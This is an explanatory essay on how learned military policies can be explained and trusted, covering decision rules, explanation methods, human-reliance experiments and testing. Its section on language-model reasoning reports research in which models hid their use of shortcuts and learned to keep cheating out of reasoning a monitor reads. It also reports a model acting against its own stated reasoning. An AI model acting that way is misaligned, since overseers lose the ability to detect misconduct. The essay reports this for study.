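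For wider ranges, decision theorists have proposed rules that don't use probabilities. The most cautious is *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table that is the road, because its worst outcome is 200 deaths rather than 210. Maximin is attractive in war because an intelligent enemy will try to bring about the worst case, as the programs trained against KataGo did. But because maximin depends only on the worst case, a commander following it would send the brigade down the road even if the enemy were almost certainly there, accepting 190 more deaths in the likely case to save ten lives in the worst one.

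*Minimax regret* compares each outcome with the best one available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Choosing the marsh could lead to at most 160 more deaths than choosing the road, and choosing the road could lead to 190 more than choosing the marsh, so the rule selects the marsh. One objection is that it would still select the marsh if the enemy were very probably beyond it. Another is that adding an option nobody wants can change which option the rule selects. Suppose the commander could also abandon the town, losing 400 lives if the enemy is on the road and none if the enemy is beyond the marsh, too far away to attack. The marsh's largest shortfall becomes 210 while the road's stays at 190, so the rule now selects the road.

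Expected value avoids both problems, but it needs a probability, and a made-up one makes a guess look like a calculation. It is also an average over many decisions, so it is of limited use to a commander who will make this decision only once. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the treatment thresholds it produces have often looked implausibly far from those doctors use, and that other researchers have built versions based on regret. They respond partly by letting the decision-maker weigh harms and benefits differently. If the commander counts deaths caused by following the policy twice as heavily as other deaths, the threshold in the table rises from 46% to 63%, and at 73% she should still choose the marsh. The weights don't determine whether she is entitled to move the danger from one group of soldiers to another.

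*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) offers a compromise that uses evidence but stays cautious. The method starts with a list of theories about how the world works, assigns each a probability, and updates these as evidence comes in. The method then keeps only the theories whose probability is above a cutoff α, and takes the highest risk of harm that any of them implies. If α is smaller than δP(i*), where P(i*) is the true theory's starting probability, the true theory stays above the cutoff throughout with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the real risk is no higher than the one calculated.

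Suppose the commander thinks it 80% likely that the marsh is firm, 15% likely that it is soft and 5% likely that the enemy has mined it, and puts the risk of disaster in these cases at 2%, 20% and 90%. The average risk is about 9%. To have 90% confidence in the bound when the true theory may have had an initial probability of only 5%, she must set α below 0.5%. The possibility of mines then stays on the list, and she has to plan for a risk of 90%. A bound this cautious would rule out most military action. She also has to calculate the bound for the road, since otherwise the method favours whatever the staff proposed. And if the real danger is not on the list, the guarantee doesn't apply.

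When the rules disagree and p remains unknown, the commander may do better to look for another order than to choose between the rules. She could hold the brigade where the two routes divide and send scouts up both, as long as the town can hold out until they report. The ship's captain has no such order, so he and the people who approved the policy must decide before the ship sails which targets the policy may fire at and what level of confidence it must reach first.

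## What explanation methods can show about a policy's action

A commander who doubts a plan to cross a marsh would have a better idea of what to check if she knew why the policy chose it. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a policy's choices. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and notes that the field has no agreed way to classify them. The main methods give very different kinds of explanation, as these invented examples show.

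| Method | What it might tell her about the marsh plan |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | The area around the bridge affected the choice more than the rest of the map |
| Comparison of scores | The policy expected a return of 7.1 from the marsh and 6.4 from the road |
| Minimal counterfactual | With one more day of rain, it would have chosen the road |
| Decision-tree copy | A simpler program that usually agrees with it picks the marsh when the enemy holds the bridge |
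| Concept in the network | A pattern that often accompanies outflanking moves was present |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph says the road is probably mined |

Any of these might sound like a good reason to cross the marsh, but they differ in how likely they are to match what produced the choice.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an input by how much each affects the output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much its action scores change, and repeat for every patch. Other methods calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour.

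Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested what people infer from saliency maps. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Many people believe that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball can reach the top layers. One agent's map lit up around the tunnel, which seemed to confirm this. Atrey and colleagues then moved the tunnel sideways in the game. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have followed, but the pattern changed with the tunnel's position and faded when the bricks moved left.

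They also tested an agent on Amidar, the game in which a different network had come to depend on seeing every enemy. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. The team altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random values. Each change affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, yet the maps stayed almost the same. Over 1,000 frames, the team found at most a very weak relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for danger. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect.

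The maps correctly recorded how altering the pixels changed the output. The error was to infer from "this area matters" that "the agent is aiming at the tunnel", and researchers rarely check such inferences. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three had any further experimental support. Blurring also produces pictures that could never occur in the game, so the network's response to them may reveal little about normal play. These tests covered one type of agent in two simple games, but a military map contains even more objects from which people could construct an unsupported explanation.

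A saliency map also doesn't show how the network uses the area it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

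On a warship, saliency maps for "missile" and "airliner" might highlight the same radar track. A captain who saw only the "missile" map would probably find it convincing. He could guard against this by also asking for the "airliner" map, since two identical maps can't explain why the network preferred one answer. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest experiments, not as explanations in themselves.

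### Comparing the scores of actions

A policy trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimated return, so its estimates are a faithful explanation of the last step of the choice. The depot drone flies to the ridge because its estimate for the ridge is 8, against 4 for the road and 2 for the river. Developers can break down the 8 by estimating the return from each part of the reward separately, a technique called *reward decomposition*. This gives −1 for battery use and 9 for the scan from the overlook (10 points, discounted by one step). The sergeant can then see that the estimated reward from detections outweighs the penalty for battery use, and can dispute that.

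Kar and colleagues made a cruder comparison for their simulated fighter jet. For each action the jet took, they calculated the average reward over 1,000 test runs and compared it with what the other five actions would have earned. Shooting and turning left did better than their alternatives. Slowing down did badly because it left the jet vulnerable to attack.

They conclude that shooting was the optimal choice in the situations where the jet shot. An average can't show that any one shot was optimal, and the jet failed in 17.5% of the runs. The comparison also can't reveal a fault in the reward, because it scores every alternative with the designers' own formula. If the formula doesn't count harm to bystanders, a shot that hits an airliner will score no worse than one that misses it.

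### Robustness regions and minimal counterfactuals

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds how much the situation would have to change before the policy chose a different action. The user lists the factors that make up a state, such as wind speed in steps of one knot and whether it is raining. The program changes one factor by one step and runs the policy on the altered state. If the action stays the same, the program adds that state to the *robustness region* and tries the states next to it. If the action changes, the program records the state as part of the boundary and stops searching in that direction. The boundary states closest to the original are the *minimal counterfactuals*, which show the smallest changes that would have altered the decision.

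Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When the taxi was beside the passenger, the fully trained policy chose "pick up", and the region contained three states that differed only in the destination. This is reassuring because picking up is right whatever the destination, but wrong if the taxi is one square away. In another position the correct action was to drive south, and the region grew to 125 states. A half-trained policy drove north by mistake from the same position, and its region contained only the original state, so any change would have altered its decision.

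Within their limits, these answers are faithful because the program queries the policy itself instead of a simplified copy. They could also help an operator on duty. If two more knots of wind would have sent the drone to the river, and the wind gauge is accurate only to within three knots, the operator shouldn't read much into the choice of the ridge. But the result shows only that wind matters, not why. The method also depends on the user's list of factors. The Amidar network relied on a full set of enemies, and the method would have exposed that fault only if somebody had listed "enemy missing" as a possible change.

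Large problems also have far too many states to search completely. Dividing each of the racing drone Swift's 31 inputs into ten steps, for example, would give 10³¹ states. Elashkin and Grumberg describe a shorter search that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. At most 62 states would lie one step from Swift's current state and 1,922 two steps away, so a computer could check them all quickly. However, coarse steps can miss a narrow range in which the policy would behave differently.

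### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the wind above 20 knots?", that ends in an action. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copies a trained network into such a tree. For the depot drone it would work as follows:

1. The network flies the drone in simulation while the software records the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
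2. The software fits a tree to those choices.
3. The tree flies the drone. It makes mistakes, so it gets into situations that the network would have avoided.
4. The software runs the network on these new situations, adds its choices to the collection and fits another tree to the whole collection.
5. After many rounds, the software keeps the tree that performs best.

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, describes the same loop. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong choice loses more points. At the depot, taking the river instead of the ridge loses 6 points. If the options in another situation were worth 5.0 and 5.1, a mistake would lose only 0.1, so the depot would count sixty times as much. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), this weighting produces significantly smaller trees than an older method that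 ignores the scores.

Anyone can trace a drone's actions if the army installs the decision tree as its policy. But if the drone still runs the network, operators who are shown the tree are reading about a different program. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that one that always agreed would make the original unnecessary. The errors may also be concentrated in the actions that operators most need explained. If 3% of a policy's actions are surprising, a tree could match the network on the other 97% and get every surprising action wrong.

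Even perfect agreement between the tree and the network wouldn't show that they work the same way. Rudin's example is a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so a second program could reproduce most of the predictions using race. The first program doesn't use race, so telling a defendant that it flagged him because he is black would be false. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use.

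A faithful tree can still be too large to understand as a whole. Six levels of questions lead to at most 64 endings, but twenty levels can lead to more than a million. An officer could follow one decision through its twenty questions, but nobody could review every ending before the drone flies.

### Concepts inside the network

Researchers can also test whether the numbers a network computes between input and output represent a human concept. For a chess concept such as control of the centre, they feed the network positions with and without it, record the numbers in one layer, and fit a simple formula that tells the two groups apart. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human concepts correspond closely to AlphaZero's internal numbers,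 although its training included no human games.

Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose a move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which are closer to the final choice of move. The concepts people recognise most easily may therefore have the least influence on the decision.

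Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the team took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some that it rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

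v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers in one layer at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Many choices of v can meet this condition, so the team took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. Each v was a candidate concept.

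The team tested each candidate concept by finding positions that illustrated it and using some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. A useful concept should help the weaker version find AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games accounted for them too well, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

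Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of these concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

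In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can drive it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection of Black's king and lets AlphaZero gain an advantage by sacrificing its queen a few moves later. If the pawn had not advanced, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

The results are good evidence that experts can come to understand a machine's surprising moves, but weaker evidence that anyone can explain what produced them. The grandmasters learned from sequences of moves, without a description of the concept, and Schut and colleagues say their own descriptions may not fully capture it. A player who can now say what the bishop move achieves can justify it, but may still not know what in the network led to it. Scores improved on only 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on two.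 No comparison group practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so part of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves.

The study also relied on resources an army might not have. The team had full access to the network and its search, saved versions from earlier in training, and some of the best chess players in the world. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), appeared nearly five years after AlphaZero's developers described the program in *Science*. An army can require its suppliers to keep old versions of a policy, but it can't get as reliable a standard for judging answers. The team could safely count AlphaZero's move as correct because AlphaZero plays better than any human. Grading a brigade staff on agreement with the policy would assume that the policy is right about the marsh.

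### The written reasoning of language models

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to successful results. The written reasoning can affect the action because the model computes each new word from the words before it. But the network also does much computation that doesn't appear in the text. If the reward depends only on the result, training doesn't require the written reasoning to be complete.

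Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model in several settings where a shortcut earned the reward. The model learned to use the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the shortcut in less than 2% of cases.

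Written reasoning can still expose misconduct. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and often still cheated. Training a model to give reassuring reasons may therefore remove evidence that developers need to detect misconduct.

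The results from 2026 are similarly mixed. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a great deal from what the agents had written. But in the CheatBench tests, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's file straight after its summarised reasoning had ruled out doing so. Summaries may also leave out something that the full text contains.

Finding a shortcut in a model's written reasoning is therefore much more informative than finding none. Suppose 20% of a planning model's recommendations rest on an improper shortcut, and the shortcut appears in the written reasoning in a quarter of those cases. If a commander finds no shortcut in the reasoning, the probability that the model used one falls only from 20% to about 16%.

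Testing the model's stated reason can reveal more. If the model's explanation for choosing the marsh is that the road is mined, the staff can delete the report of mines and run the model again. If it still chooses the marsh, the mines weren't necessary to its choice, even though the explanation cited them.

### Whether opacity is the price of performance

An army would have less use for these methods if a policy that people could read performed as well as a neural network. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She criticises a well-known DARPA chart that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, because the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. For example, three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending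 as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

She also argues that a readable model can end up more accurate because people notice its mistakes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger improvements came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

Her examples are mostly predictions about a person or a piece of equipment. A policy has to choose a long sequence of actions, and results for policies are less encouraging. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that decision trees trained to copy a network perform poorly when they can't imitate it closely. Andrulis and colleagues say that policies designed to be readable have performed poorly, and they think a simplified model is unlikely to preserve a superhuman strategy. They work partly for an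 AI company and offer this as a judgement, but no one seems to have produced a readable policy that plays Go like AlphaGo.

Some of the loss comes from the copying, though, and better methods can reduce it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible performance for their size. In a lunar-landing game, *MoËT* (2019) outperformed VIPER by combining several small trees. So a poor copy doesn't prove that a good readable policy is impossible. Saulières lists 54 works that try to learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that copy an opaque one.

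Rudin's case is strongest for choosing travellers to search at a border, where the inputs may be a short table of facts and officials can record what each search found. It is weakest for planning a brigade's attack, where the German Army's simulated agent once chose among 58,000 coded actions at each step. For a missile intercept or a drone patrol, the way to find out is probably to train a readable policy on the same simulator and compare its score with the network's. This costs little compared with the price of a weapon. If the readable policy succeeds 96% of the time and the network 97%, the buyer knows that choosing the network means giving up the explanation for one percentage point. A supplier who hasn't made this comparison has no basis for claiming that the system needs to be opaque.

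## Whether explanations improve the human decision

An explanation can be faithful without helping a commander make a better decision about whether to send her brigade through a marsh. She may not have time to read it, or it may only make her more confident in a bad plan. Testing whether explanations help requires observing how people use them, and a few researchers have begun to run such experiments with soldiers.

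### Accepting more advice and deciding better

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Psychologists call the tendencies behind these errors automation bias and algorithm aversion, respectively. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors as far as the available information allows.

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, gives an example of over-reliance from Iraq in 2003, when Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations. This contributed to the loss of two friendly aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of under-reliance from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected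 the identification. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, instead blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The two accounts therefore suggest opposite lessons about how much the crew should have trusted the system.

People can accept more of a system's recommendations without making better decisions. In an invented example, a targeting system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an officer reviews them on three different displays.

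| Display | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 | 18 | 86 | 70 |
| Informative explanation | 68 | 3 | 71 | 85 |

A decision is correct when the human accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. The persuasive explanation raises acceptances from 62 to 86, so it would rank first in an experiment that counted only acceptances. But it adds no correct decisions and triples the number of wrong attacks. If a wrong attack does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the persuasive explanation lowers the overall result from −4 to −112, while the informative explanation raises it to +38.

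### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real targeting tool's interface and functions. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

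Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

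According to the abstract, explanatory features reduced the aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and the human source. A commenter on Schneier on Security, referring to the paper's figures, describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike scenario.

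If that description is right, the participants saw evidence about the target rather than an explanation of how the software reached its recommendation. An officer who learns that a vehicle has visited a known weapons store three times can look for reasons to doubt that, even if she doesn't know how the network weighed it. The study therefore gives some support for showing people evidence they can check, but it has little bearing on saliency maps or decision-tree copies, which describe the software.

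The aversion may also have been reasonable. A commander should want more certainty before an attack that could kill many civilians, whoever recommends it. Demanding more certainty from the software than from an intelligence officer makes sense if the software is less accurate, or if people know less about its accuracy. It is under-reliance only if the software deserved as much trust as the officer.

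Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the number of correct decisions. The gap in approval between AI and human recommendations could have closed because people approved more of the AI's good recommendations, approved more of its bad ones, or became stricter with the human analysts. Shereshevsky also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and explaining the software would not reduce vengefulness.

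People sometimes give AI advice no weight. The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could perceive for themselves not to rely on the AI. The researchers warn against assuming that the same would happen on a battlefield. A brigade commander is in a different position because she can't see what is beyond the marsh.

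### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues used a task with a known answer, so they could distinguish good reliance on advice from bad. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether pictured aircraft were their own side's or the enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

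The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the public.

Skill might explain part of this difference, although the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about chance, while the cadets got 77%, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers.

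Kahn and colleagues also report that people failed to follow correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They classed 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as this kind of aversion, but these figures probably exaggerate it. The paper describes a sample of cases where the AI contradicted the first answer. However, the cadets received AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier rounds, or 519, and the analysis counts 516 trials. It therefore seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to change. If about half the advice was correct, the cadets "rejected" 229 of roughly 258 correct recommendations, but many of them had probably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

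The cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to the information they had. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random under both labels, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who trusts a similar label on a real product relies on someone having checked that it is true.

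None of the advisers gave reasons, so the experiment measures reliance on advice and not the effect of explanations. On explanations, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs for preventing automation bias make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

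Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes several measures of the first kind. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgment, and questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. Before a strike, the decision-maker would state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. Besides taking time, these measures have the drawback that people who commit to an answer first, as in *Beyond AI advice*, seldom switch when the AI is right.

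### Whether the user or the engineer needs the explanation

Wood argues that explanations mainly help the people who design military AI and investigate its faults. Engineers can use them to correct a system in training, or to find out why it did something unwanted on a mission. He thinks they are much less useful to the people who operate these systems in combat.

If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Explanations prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and type of target it might encounter, so the list would be either too long to use or incomplete. If someone supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that the system got wrong, while a full one may take too long to read during combat and may make sense only to a computer scientist.

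Wood also expects explanations to create false confidence. After a system has performed well for months, its operators may treat its explanations as justifications and overlook a flawed one. An army may assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another, although each has its own quirks. Officials may treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable to deploy. He would put more effort into pairing each system with people who know it as well as a dog handler knows a dog.

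His argument about time is convincing for the captain with a missile twenty seconds away, but not for a brigade staff with a whole night to decide. Even with that much time, asking for reasons causes delay, as it did in the Carnegie simulation of a Taiwan crisis. The simulation shows that leaders may want reasons enough to spend time on them, but it doesn't show whether the answers improved their decisions.

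The Israeli results don't settle whether explanations give people false confidence. Personnel who approved more of the system's strikes after seeing source data may have been judging better, or the data may merely have reassured them. To find out, researchers could attach source data to recommendations they know to be right or wrong, like those in the West Point task, and see whether people reject more of the wrong ones.

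Roy Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, who lead data-science work for the Dutch armed forces, are more worried about buying systems that nobody in government understands. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025), they complain that companies either don't adapt their advanced methods for transparency or keep them secret for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They suggest that a product could stay closed to the general market while trusted government partners audit it under strict contracts. They also want AI literacy at every level of the armed forces, so that officials can judge suppliers' claims.

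Lindelauf and Meerveld don't address Wood directly, but their position is partly compatible with Wood's, because the auditors would be doing the kind of work for which Wood thinks explanations are useful. But an audit removes only secrecy, and a network like the one controlling the racing drone Swift is opaque even to the team that built it. Lindelauf and Meerveld say that even for recognising objects, explainability depends heavily on the model and its training data, and often gets worse when the data shift. An explanation could therefore fail in the unfamiliar conditions where an officer most needs it.

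Lindelauf and Meerveld disagree with Wood more about the user. They want researchers to establish what level and type of explanation a commander can understand in a particular operation. Wood thinks that someone who understands an explanation may still be worse at predicting the system than someone who has worked with it for a long time.

The West Point results only weakly support the idea that AI literacy helps people resist wrong advice. The cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.25 for the public, and they were better at resisting wrong advice. But once Kahn and colleagues accounted for which group a person belonged to, AI background did not significantly predict who would resist. The difference may have come from military training or from the kind of person West Point admits. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which automation bias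 followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, where beginners are overconfident. A short course on AI could make an officer more trusting without making her better at spotting errors.

The experiments so far give armies more reason to show an officer evidence she can check than to show her how the network works. Wood's doubts apply mainly to explanations of how the network works. Lindelauf and Meerveld are right that the buyer needs more explanation than the operator does, because the buyer has time to investigate and can still refuse the product.

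### What a vignette leaves out

A vignette is a short invented scenario that asks for a decision, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for the answer. A commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli personnel were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them.

Participants in experiments also receive far more wrong advice than a good system would give. At West Point, about half the advice was wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may barely look at the next one, so the cadets' 8.3% could be too low for a system with an excellent record.

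Reports from Gaza describe cursory checks of a system's proposed targets, in contrast to the aversion in the Israeli experiments. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, a system that reportedly identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking a proposed target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Sources said that an internal assessment found roughly one in ten identifications to be wrong, but nobody outside has audited that figure. Israel disputes the investigation's account and says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed in it does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's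 use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

The officer's account, if accurate, is compatible with the experiments because the workload was so different. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. An explanation that takes two minutes to read may help someone judging a handful of scenarios and go unread by someone with hundreds to clear overnight. Shereshevsky is concerned about volume even when every target is lawful. He suggests that a human process might find a hundred targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. Armies might then attack many targets that they would previously have left alone, an effect that a study of individual approvals would not measure.

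A vignette also shows participants the option they must judge, whereas Talbert's "triage trap" occurs earlier, when software filters out alternatives before the commander sees them. In one training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a role-player leaving in a simple disguise with his head down. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested that he had left. An explanation of the top-ranked feeds would not have revealed him. Similarly, a commander could receive an excellent explanation of why the policy ranks the marsh above the road and never learn that it had discarded a third route.

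## Grounds for confidence other than an explanation

An army that can't explain a policy's decision may still have reasons to rely on the policy. People routinely trust bridges, medicines and other people they can't explain, usually because of a track record, an independent check or a limit on the damage a mistake can do. Similar evidence is available for learned policies, but it supports narrower claims than its advocates sometimes suggest.

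### Counting failures in tests

Suppose a policy that isolates infected computers gets through 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. If a policy does get through them, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it is as valid for an opaque network as for a ten-line program. The number of trials needed without a failure is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

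Few weapons can be tested that many times. Nobody will fire 300 missiles at a warship to test how well a policy assigns interceptors, so most trials will take place in a simulator, and the bound will apply only to the simulator.

The trials also have to contain the same mix of situations that the policy will meet in use. If a policy always fails in a situation that comes up once in a thousand cases, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing that situation. It would be just as rare in peacetime use, but an enemy who discovered it could cause it every day.

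Probasco and colleagues recommend testing a system under different operational conditions and telling its users where it performs poorly. Testers could run 300 trials for each condition that worries them, such as rain, jamming or a crowded road. However, ten conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, and testing every combination this way would require over 300,000 failure-free trials. Those trials would still cover only conditions that somebody had thought of. A narrow tool needs far less testing. One example from Probasco and colleagues is software that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper at a given point could see. They are more worried about all-purpose assistants built on language models.

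A test run without failures is weaker evidence if the developers kept testing new versions until they got one. Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a policy, all with a true failure rate of 1.5%, and puts each through 300 trials. There is a 66% chance that at least one version will have no failures. A buyer who sees only that version's results will wrongly conclude that it probably fails less than 1% of the time. Testing the chosen version in a new set of trials would guard against this.

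### Agreement between systems

Hill and Blair think commanders can justifiably trust a plan they don't understand if several independently developed AIs agree on it. They base this on artillery practice, in which a mission goes ahead only when separately calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. Their proposed method, *calibration by consensus*, would similarly accept a recommendation only if the other systems' outputs are compatible with it.

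*Calibration by disagreement* is based on how gunners adjust their fire. They expect the first rounds to miss and use the size and direction of the miss to correct their aim. Hill and Blair would treat disagreement between AIs as a possible sign of bias, bad data or unpredictable behaviour and have a person investigate. Both checks would run at machine speed, so people wouldn't have to review every output.

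The value of the agreement depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to isolate a server, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose half of each system's errors come from a shared flaw, such as a fault in the simulator that trained them. The flaw alone makes all three wrong in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time.

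| Outcome | Independent errors | Half of each system's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| Systems disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |

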